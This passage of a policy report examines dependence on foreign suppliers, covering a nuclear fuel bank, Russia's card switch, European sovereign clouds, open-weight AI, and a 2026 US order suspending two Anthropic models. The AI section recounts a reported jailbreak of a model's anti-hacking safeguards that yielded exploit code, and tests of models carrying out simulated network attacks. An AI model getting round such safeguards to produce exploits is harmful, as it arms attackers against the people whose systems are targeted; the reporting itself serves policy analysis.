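The long-term agreement bound the United States itself, the government that could cut off the fuel, yet a change in US law was enough to end the supply. India's bargaining power came less from the American promise than from the used fuel at Tarapur, which contained plutonium. India maintained that an American breach would free it to reprocess that fuel as it liked, and the deal for France to supply the station let Washington avoid the question. China and Russia later supplied it too.

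India negotiated harder over a new nuclear agreement with the United States than it had before. During the talks in 2006, the United States said it would support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against interruptions over the lifetime of India's reactors, and promised to help India find other suppliers if deliveries stopped. But in September 2008, President Bush told Congress that these commitments were political and not legally binding.

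### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities for the United Nations system, owns a uranium reserve for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, proposed the reserve in 2006 and offered 50 million dollars from the investor Warren Buffett if governments added 100 million. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kazakhstan did so. The 150 million dollars was to cover the uranium, the building and about twenty years of operation.

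The agency's governing board approved the bank in December 2010. Some developing countries had worried that the bank would be used to argue against their building their own enrichment plants, so the board made clear that countries using it would keep the right to do so. Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015, and the uranium arrived in late 2019 from the French company Orano and the Kazakh company Kazatomprom.

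The stock is about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which could fuel a 1,000-megawatt reactor for about three years. At 60 euros per megawatt-hour, such a reactor earns around 1.3 million euros a day, so preventing a stoppage of three to four months would be worth as much as the bank's total cost.

Under the host agreement, the uranium belongs to the IAEA, which controls its release. Kazakhstan stores and guards it at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk and must let shipments leave. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency arranged transit through Russia, under a 2015 agreement, and through China. A country on bad terms with both might have to wait for the agency to arrange another route, perhaps across the Caspian Sea.

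An IAEA member can buy from the agency's fuel bank if an exceptional disruption has stopped its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way. The member must have an agreement that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under the agency's inspection, and the agency must have no unresolved concerns about diverted material. The buyer pays the market price in advance, which lets the agency refill the bank. The director general judges each request against these criteria, so an unpopular state doesn't need to win other members' votes.

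India would not qualify for fuel from the bank because it has never put all its nuclear activities under inspection. The bank would therefore not have helped with the cutoff at Tarapur, which happened for the same reason. The inspection requirement made the bank acceptable to the governments that paid for it. The bank protects a country against a supplier's change of policy or a trade war, but not against a dispute over weapons like the one that caused the best-known interruption.

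No country is known to have drawn on the fuel bank, perhaps because it deters cutoffs or because ordinary fuel suppliers are already reliable. The second explanation seems more likely, since the commercial market has worked well for most buyers.

A buyer also needs a manufacturer to turn the enriched uranium into fuel assemblies designed for its particular reactor. Ukraine needed well over a decade to bring American-made assemblies into regular use in its Soviet-designed reactors. If the country that cut off the uranium also makes the assemblies, the bank can replace only the uranium.

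### Comparing the two deposits

The fuel bank has several protections that software escrow often lacks. Its custodian is an international organisation with immunities, its release criteria depend on the user's loss of supply rather than the supplier's bankruptcy, and the buyer needs nothing from the former supplier to obtain the uranium. Inspectors can also check the deposit by weighing the cylinders and sampling their contents, whereas an escrow agent can fully verify source code only by building it.

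The larger difference between nuclear fuel and cloud services is how quickly a cutoff does damage. A reactor normally runs for one to two years between refuellings, and operators order fuel well in advance, so a ban on deliveries may do no damage for months. After the licence refusal of 1980, the two governments had more than two years to find another supplier for Tarapur. A cloud service can stop within minutes, before the customer has notified the escrow agent.

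Uranium in a sealed cylinder also keeps its value for decades with little attention. Source code soon falls behind the service it came from and is useless without servers and engineers who know how to run it. But copying code costs almost nothing, so one deposit could serve every affected customer at once, while the bank could supply only one large reactor for three years. A provider cannot take back source code once someone else has read it, so it has a reason to insist on narrow release events.

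Rehearsing a rebuild can make up for some of the code's disadvantages. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, which faces a 5% yearly chance of losing 2 million euros a day, would need 120 days to turn an untested deposit into a working service. Compared with the original 180 days, this saves an average of 6 million euros a year. If its engineers regularly rebuild the service from the deposit and can do it in 20 days, the firm saves another 10 million a year, so most of the benefit depends on rehearsal.

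## Running the system under local control

Rebuilding a service from an escrowed copy takes time, even if engineers have practised it. Users avoid most of that delay if the service already runs on equipment in their own country. Providers sell many arrangements as local or "sovereign" hosting, and some would stop working as soon as the foreign parent company had to withdraw.

### Five degrees of local hosting

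In the weakest arrangement, the provider stores the customer's data in the customer's country and runs everything else from abroad. Microsoft finished a programme of this kind for the European Union and its close neighbours in 2025. This arrangement helps with privacy law, but the provider can still close the customer's accounts, leaving the customer unable to open the files stored in its own country. Customers who hold their own encryption keys can stop the provider from reading their data, but not from cutting off the service.

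A local subsidiary that owns the data centres, like Microsoft's Irish company, has to obey local courts, but it may lack the passwords or software to keep running without its parent. Having local staff do the daily work solves part of that problem, because a court-appointed administrator would have people who can restart servers and manage accounts. The staff may still depend on the parent for updates or for permission to log in.

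The fourth degree is a service that keeps running when its link to the parent is cut. Microsoft's Azure Local, which runs cloud software on the customer's own machines, normally has to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing programs keep running, but the customer can't set up new virtual machines. Microsoft has since announced a disconnected mode for Azure Local and a version of its office software for such systems.

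With full possession, the dependent also has the source code, the right to change it and the engineers to do it, so it can repair the system as well as run it. Open-source software makes this possible for anyone with the engineers, which is one attraction of the office suite that the International Criminal Court adopted. Nayara's SAP programs fell between the last two degrees, because they kept running but the company could not get patches or new keys.

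Local hosting also exposes a system to local dangers. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Amazon Web Services (AWS) helped 42 Ukrainian authorities move more than ten petabytes of data out of reach of Russian missiles. AWS representative Julien Lépine described this under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). A state that fears invasion more than sanctions may be safer with a copy of its data abroad.

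### Russia's payment switch

Russia's card payment system is the clearest test of local control. When a customer pays by card, a computer system called a switch passes the request from the shop's bank to the customer's bank and works out what each bank owes. Until 2015, Visa and Mastercard processed most Russian card payments on switches abroad, even when both banks were in Russia.

On 20 March 2014 the United States announced sanctions over Russia's annexation of Crimea, and Visa and MasterCard abruptly stopped processing payments for three Russian banks. *Central Bank to Create National Payment System From Scratch* (Hobson, 2014) reported that the Russian cabinet decided on 16 April to set up a new company under the central bank. The company was to build a national payment system within six months, using technology from two existing Russian systems.

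Parliament then required every card payment made in Russia to go through the national switch by the end of March 2015. According to BOFIT (2015), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, Visa and Mastercard handled 95% of Russian card payments at the time. A card company that kept processing abroad would have had to deposit so much collateral with the central bank that its Russian business would lose money. Cooperating let the two companies keep a profitable market. According to a central bank official in The Moscow Times' *MasterCard, Visa Now Process Russian Payments Through Sanction-Proof System*, Mastercard's payments moved to the switch in April 2015 and Visa's in late May. Visa's move came about 14 months after the first cutoff.

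The new switch was also a new point of failure. It broke down for five hours early on 29 April 2015, and Russia processed no Visa or Mastercard payments until it was restored, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's State-Run Replacement for Visa and MasterCard Crashes* (2015). By June it was handling 10 to 12 million transactions a day without disruption, central bank managers told the news agency TASS.

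On 5 March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Mastercard announced that it was suspending its network in Russia and would no longer support Russian banks' cards "inside or outside of Russia". The next day Mastercard (2022) added a note explaining that the central bank's switch processed all domestic payments, and that the company would not have "any ability to block them". Visa stopped supporting Russian cards abroad on 11 March, a day later than planned.

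The cards kept working inside Russia. The Bank of Russia told cardholders in *All payment cards issued by Russian banks continue to operate as normal* (2022) that they could still pay in shops, withdraw cash and transfer money. The cards stopped working abroad and in foreign online shops, and Apple Pay and Google Pay became unavailable. The central bank had an interest in calming the public, but Mastercard, which had just announced its departure, confirmed that the cards would still work inside Russia.

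The switch protected most of the domestic card market. In the last quarter of 2021, Russia's own Mir cards made up only 25.7% of the value of card transactions in the country, according to the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System Oversight Results 2021–2022* (2023). Foreign-brand cards made up nearly all the rest. A law passed in March 2022 would have come too late, because moving payments to the switch had taken over a year and needed the card companies' help.

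Domestic card payments also suited local control unusually well. Both banks were Russian, the money was in roubles, and the switch had handled every transaction for almost seven years, so its staff were already doing the work the cutoff would require. Russia could not do the same for payments abroad, where other countries' banks had to cooperate. In March 2022 Mir cards worked in ten foreign countries and territories, including Turkey. That September the US Treasury warned that banks dealing with the Mir operator risked sanctions, and Turkish banks stopped accepting the cards.

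### How the stranded cards aged

After 2022, Russian banks extended or dropped the expiry dates on their Visa and Mastercard cards. The chips were harder to keep valid because they contain security certificates, digital credentials that show a card is genuine, which the card companies used to renew. According to www1.ru (2025), the certificates expired for the first time at the end of 2024, but Interfax's *CBR continuing talks with banks on phasing out Visa, Mastercard cards* (2025) gives the expiry date as 1 January 2026.

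The cards still worked after the certificates expired, but they were less secure. In autumn 2025 the head of the switch company called for limits on expired cards, while the central bank promised to avoid abrupt steps. By May 2026 Visa and Mastercard's share of the Russian market had fallen below 17%, a central bank official said in Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026). The switch company now plans to remove the remaining cards by making them unprofitable, cutting the fee that the issuing bank earns on each payment to 1% in 2027 and to zero in 2028, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to phase out Visa and Mastercard* (2026).

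The frozen system gave Russia several years to replace the foreign cards, and most people had moved to the domestic brand before the old technology became a serious problem.

### European clouds built on American software

A cloud service is harder to take over than a payment switch, because it consists of hundreds of programs that the supplier changes constantly. Several European ventures deal with this by running an American company's software themselves, and Amazon has built a separate European cloud.

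Orange and Capgemini each own half of Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud and office software to French public bodies and critical industries. Microsoft owns no shares in Bleu, and Bleu's equipment has no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud. Delos, an SAP subsidiary, provides a similar service to the German public sector. TechRadar reports that Bleu and Delos have agreed to help each other in emergencies such as a military conflict or a cyberattack.

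S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software. Google has a 5% stake and a non-voting observer's seat. Google places each update in a quarantine area, and Thales decides whether to install it. In December 2025 S3NS received France's SecNumCloud qualification, a security standard that also limits non-European ownership and requires a plan for leaving the supplier. Google's representative told the inquiry that reaching a working product had taken five years. Bleu was still waiting for the same qualification at the time of the hearing.

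The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in January 2026 with data centres in Germany. Amazon says that European staff run it, that they hold a copy of the source code, and that the service could keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world.

| Cloud | Operator | American supplier's stake | How it would continue without the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft, none | Microsoft expects serious risk to build up over half-years |
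| Delos | SAP | Microsoft, none | Emergency right to use Microsoft's code |
| S3NS | Thales | Google, 5% | Thales pledges 12 months without updates |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Full ownership | European copy of the code; 12 months' contractual notice before services end |

A period of safe running shortens the harm in the earlier model. If the service runs for R days after the supplier leaves, and a substitute takes T days to prepare, the dependent loses service for only T − R days:

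expected yearly loss = p × d × (T − R), or zero if R is at least T

The firm in the earlier example had a 5% yearly chance of a cutoff, would lose 2 million euros a day without service, and needed 180 days to put a substitute in place. If it could run the existing system safely for 12 months after a cutoff, the substitute would be ready in time and it would lose nothing. If a security flaw forced it to shut the system down after 30 days, it would lose 150 days of service, and its expected loss would be 15 million euros a year, only slightly below the original 18 million. The result depends heavily on whether the system can really run safely for a year.

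Ownership matters as much as engineering. Some American sanctions, including those on Cuba and Iran, apply directly to foreign companies that Americans own or control, so the US government could give orders to Amazon's European cloud as well as to its parent. Such an order could override Amazon's contractual promise of 12 months' notice. But a German court could do more with the European cloud than with an ordinary sales office. If it appointed an administrator, as the Paris court did at Fruehauf-France, the staff, machines and code would already be in Europe.

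Bleu and S3NS have no American parent but remain exposed to over-compliance. Bleu's chief executive, Jean Coumaros, says in Capgemini's *From policy to platform* that Bleu refuses to serve companies outside the Union partly to stay out of reach of American law. But Capgemini earns more than a quarter of its revenue in North America. If the United States blacklisted one of Bleu's customers, Capgemini would face a choice similar to Telekom's with Bank Melli, and Bleu's separate machines would not make that choice easier. The Blocking Statute could bind Bleu only if the annex listed the sanctions concerned.

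### What fails first

Licence checks can fail within weeks if the software has to contact its supplier. A disconnected system should not have this problem if the customer has already installed all the necessary keys. Adding machines or users may require new keys.

Security patches are the next concern. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, cited an estimate by the French cybersecurity agency that attackers need five days on average to exploit a missed update, and said other professionals had told her 24 hours. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, replied that a single flaw rarely lets an attacker in, because an attack may need ten or twenty steps and defenders can block one of them without a patch. He estimated that a system without updates would take half-years to become seriously risky, though he said he did not know the details of Bleu's set-up.

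His estimate is plausible for a well-defended system today, but AI is making attacks cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best AI model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. A year without patches could therefore be much more dangerous in 2028 than in 2025.

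Access to source code may let the operator write its own patches, but Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* presents S3NS's access to Google's code mainly as a way to audit it. Finding and repairing flaws across a whole cloud takes many more engineers than an audit, and S3NS has had little reason to practise while Google sends finished patches. The operator would also lose information about new attacks. Coumaros notes that threat-detection tools work well because they gather data worldwide, which conflicts with strict limits on data entering and leaving an isolated cloud.

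Public websites need certificates so that browsers will trust the connection. Each certificate expires on a fixed date, and those issued since March 2026 may last at most 200 days. When Russian sites lost their foreign certificate issuers in 2022, the government created its own issuer, but few browsers besides Russia's Yandex accepted it. A cloud can issue certificates for its internal traffic, but it still needs an outside issuer for public pages, and some of the largest issuers are American.

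Hardware lasts longest, since operators usually replace servers after about five years and can store spare disks and power supplies. According to Coumaros, all European clouds use American or Asian hardware, including those that claim the highest sovereignty. Many also rely on VMware, an American product that divides one physical machine into many virtual ones. Coumaros has a commercial interest in saying so, because Bleu's customers might otherwise prefer a supplier that does not use Microsoft's software.

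### European rules on cloud sovereignty

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers a right to leave a cloud provider. The provider may demand at most two months' notice and normally has 30 days to help move the data. From January 2027 it cannot charge for this help. The procedure works well for a customer leaving over price, but it depends on the provider's cooperation, which an American sanctions order could forbid.

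In October 2025 the European Commission published criteria for its own purchases of cloud services. It scores suppliers in eight areas, including legal position, supply chain and technology, and uses five levels of sovereignty. The highest level requires complete European control and no critical dependence on suppliers outside the Union. Google's representative told the French inquiry that the Commission had already chosen a consortium including S3NS for some of its sensitive work. S3NS could hardly reach the highest level while it depends on Google's software, so the Commission evidently accepts some dependence in return for a wider range of services.

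In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act. It would let the Union designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and keep high-risk suppliers from those countries out of critical infrastructure. The proposal deals mainly with spying and sabotage, so it would do little for a customer whose trusted supplier is ordered to withdraw. The Commission also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act for 2026 to expand European data-centre capacity and set common rules for public buyers.

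France already requires its central government to keep sensitive data on clouds with the SecNumCloud qualification, according to Coumaros. He wants a single European certificate because providers now need a separate one in each country. But he expects governments to agree on cybersecurity and leave out protection from foreign laws. A certificate without that protection would give buyers little information about the risk of cutoffs. Public buyers could instead require suppliers to disconnect the service for a few weeks each year, and check during that time that it still works and that staff can install a patch they wrote themselves.

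### Open-weight AI models

Once a ministry has downloaded an open-weight AI model to its own machines, the developer can delete the download page or change the licence for later versions, but it cannot switch the copy off. The copy runs on freely available software, needs no certificate and does not have to contact its developer. If the ministry runs the model on rented American servers, however, the server company can still cut off access.

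A narrow task can run on modest hardware. For *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) built an alternative to the Portuguese government's chatbot, which runs on a large technology company's system and helps people find their way through more than 2,300 public services. Their version searches the government's web pages for relevant passages, and a small open model writes an answer from them. They stored each of the model's numbers in four bits, so the system fits in about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a few consumer graphics cards can supply. They reported that it performed similarly to the commercial chatbot on their test questions. However, the researchers chose those questions themselves, and the task favours a small model because the answers are already in the documents.

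The largest open models need far more memory. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, the file alone takes up 1.4 terabytes, about 29 times the memory of the Portuguese system. A server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each holds about 1.1 terabytes, so at least two are needed just to load the model. A government with many users would need many more. These servers typically cost several hundred thousand dollars each, and they may be difficult to buy in a crisis because the United States controls the export of the most advanced chips.

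Open models were still behind the best closed ones in the summer of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report an assessment in which the British and American governments' AI testing bodies compared the open model Kimi K3 with leading closed models on cyberattacks. Across 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from them than these figures suggest. Both sides have released stronger models since.

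The gap also depends on developers continuing to publish open models. American companies such as Meta pioneered large ones, but Chinese companies now lead. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the Chinese government could restrict future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries that treat these models as insurance against a US cutoff therefore depend on another government's policy. A ban would not affect existing copies, so these countries should keep their own instead of relying on a download site. The largest such site, Hugging Face, is American.

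A provider could also give a dependent a copy of a closed model to run locally, as Google already does with some of its AI on disconnected systems, but export law may restrict this. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The next administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main duties took effect, but left in place the law that had allowed it. If a similar rule returned, local copies already delivered would keep working, but updated ones might need a licence.

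### How a frozen model ages

If new releases stopped, a dependent would be left with the model it already had. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluation group METR reported that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time. If the trend continued, the best models would be ahead of a frozen one by a factor of

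2^(months ÷ 3.6)

The best models would complete tasks about 3 times as long as a frozen copy could after six months, 10 times as long after a year and 100 times as long after two years. In METR's latest tests, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A copy frozen at that level would still do 27-hour tasks a year later, but the best models would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

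An open model would start out behind the best closed models. If the gap were six months when releases stopped, the open model could handle tasks of about 8.5 hours. A year later the gap would be 18 months, and the best models could handle tasks 32 times as long.

The extrapolation is uncertain because METR's tasks are mostly software work and the trend could slow down or speed up. The dependent could also improve its copy by training it further on its own data or giving it better tools. A task ten times as long is also not necessarily worth ten times as much.

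How much a model's ageing matters depends on the task. A chatbot that explains how to renew a passport will answer as well next year as it does today, though it may need updated documents. If a bank uses a model to find weaknesses in its software, attackers would be using newer models, so a frozen copy may become inadequate within months even though it works as well as it did on the first day.

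## The June 2026 withdrawal of two AI models

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Users of closed AI models usually have no copy they can keep running, because the models stay on the developer's servers.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was available to the general public, with strong safeguards that included smaller AI systems to block requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted members of a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, to find weaknesses in important systems before attackers did. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine...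 et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access before the order, in sectors such as energy, water and health.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* cites a Politico report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

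On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the cutoff.

### Is-informed letters and the meaning of "export"

The US Commerce Department normally changes its export controls by publishing a rule. It can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular transaction, which takes effect at once. The department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department does not publish the letters, so customers who lose a service may never see the terms.

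Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

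It is harder to say whether a person who uses a model remotely has received an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis by a law professor (Rozenshtein, 2026), considers what the department might be controlling. If it is the model's weights (its trained parameters), the law fits well, because sending them abroad is plainly an export. Showing them to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export under the "deemed export" rule. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so this reading would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.

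The department might instead be controlling dangerous outputs. Export law covers information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, so a working attack program written by the model could qualify. This risk would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block such outputs, which was in dispute.

The broadest reading treats any use of the model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and all three were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to clarify existing law.

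This legal uncertainty did not protect any users. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible, and Anthropic complied within hours without going to court. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government, arguing that the order exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls before the court ruled, which probably left it little to decide. Anthropic's customers did not get the advance notice that gave WeChat users time to obtain a court order before the 2020 ban took effect.

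### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The order followed a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that it might be possible to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable 5's safeguards, according to NDTV. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or take the model down. He said the government had acted "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reported.

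Officials had also been unhappy for weeks about who was using Mythos. In *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review, two unnamed White House officials said that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that roughly 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly revoked that company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld a partner's name.

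Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later added that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

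Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and also concluded that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Their judgment suggests that the demonstrated flaw was minor, but it doesn't settle whether officials, who had about a day to decide, could have been confident that nobody would get further with the same technique.

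The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay its new models and that the company had declined, according to Lawfare.

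### Why the motive is disputed

The suspicion of a political motive comes mainly from an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the defence department labelled it a supply chain risk. President Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

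Other evidence suggests a security motive. The CIA and the National Security Agency had pushed for export controls, according to the Post's sources. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that later in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That request weakens the claim that officials singled out Anthropic, though OpenAI received only a request, before release, while Anthropic received an order with a threat of prosecution after release.

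*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that most of the public record comes second-hand from people with an interest in the outcome. The two motives are also compatible, since officials who already distrusted a company would be quicker to believe the worst about its product.

On either account, the government was not trying to punish the foreign users. A guarantee that covered only politically motivated cutoffs would therefore have required them to prove a motive that even American lawyers could not establish. Intelsat's agreement avoids this problem because it treats a denial of service on any non-commercial ground as a failure.

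### What foreign users' protections did

Contracts do not seem to have helped. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, companies and public bodies in allied states had no notice of the cutoff and no claim under their contracts. One of their two sources, the Mayer Brown note, does not discuss customers' contracts, so their statement may be too broad. But it fits the usual terms, which let a provider stop service to obey the law. A promise to contest such an order, like Microsoft's, would probably not have kept the models running either.

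Regional cloud hosting did not protect customers either. They could reach Anthropic's models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, some of which have data centres in many countries. Anthropic had to re-enable access on all three when the controls ended. The licence requirement covered any destination worldwide and any foreign person, so it applied whether a request went to a server in Frankfurt or in Virginia.

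Britain's alliance with the United States did not win it an exemption from the order. Britain lobbied the White House over the following weekend, but The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the answer was "zero chance". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated any relaxation was more likely to apply globally. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the order contained no exception for it. The first relaxation, on 26 June, applied to American organisations.

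The European Union had only just been offered access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* reported on 1 June 2026 that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to join Project Glasswing. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls this a negotiated agreement, but Agence Europe reported at the time that the two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access, so ENISA probably had no working access to lose on 12 June.

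Even before the order, Anthropic had told Brussels that it needed the American government's permission to give the EU access to Mythos, and the administration generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, which relays CNBC. After the order, the Commission said that measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). It also began to negotiate with the White House.

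European law was another possible route to access. Earlier in the year, IAPP reported that a Commission spokesperson had said the Union would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, but the same spokesperson credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which does not suggest that the Commission had used those powers. By then Anthropic had launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

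| Users | Effect of the June order | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General users of Fable 5 | Cut off on 12 June | Restored from 1 July |
| Selected US organisations using Mythos 5 | Cut off on 12 June | Restored from 26 June |
| Foreign organisations using Mythos 5 | Cut off on 12 June | Still under discussion on 30 June |
| ENISA | Talks on an offer delayed | Mythos 5 by 10 September, without Mythos 5.1 |

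The harm was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could fall back on a slightly older one, and because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. The firm in the earlier example, which loses 2 million euros a day without service, would have lost 38 million over 19 days if it had depended entirely on Fable 5. A standby system that takes 20 days to start would not have prevented any of that loss. Few firms can have been so dependent on such a new model, but a similar order covering all of a provider's models would affect many firms that are.

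The organisations using Mythos for defence had fewer alternatives because, according to Anthropic, it was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also affected cyber defenders from America's international partners. The European Union was partly protected, since OpenAI had given it access to a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 in May. But OpenAI is also American, so the US government could have ordered that access cut off too.

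### What restored service

The models came back because Anthropic resolved the US government's concerns. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

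Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The Post's sources said officials wanted a full account of everyone who had received Mythos.

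Foreign governments had little visible part in the settlement. The American government had its own reasons to hurry because, as Rozenshtein observed, a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. This gave foreign customers some indirect influence, since part of that confidence was theirs.

The same pressure might be weaker next time. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, the order also cut off Americans, and the company described the product as used by hundreds of millions of people. If providers learn to verify nationality, a government could bar foreigners while its own citizens keep the service. Under the earlier model of the cutter's decision, that government would have less to lose from a cutoff and be more likely to order one.

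### The G7 and "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June, starting three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about a scheme for "trusted partners". These partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the advanced models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report.

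President Macron argued that the scheme was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could stop at any moment (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, said that democracies needed unrestricted access to protect their critical infrastructure. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited the interdependence of American and European financial systems.

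The summit ended without an agreement on access. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how advanced AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Clubic pointed out that Washington would define trusted-partner status and could revoke it on its own, so the scheme would resemble a licence more than a guarantee.

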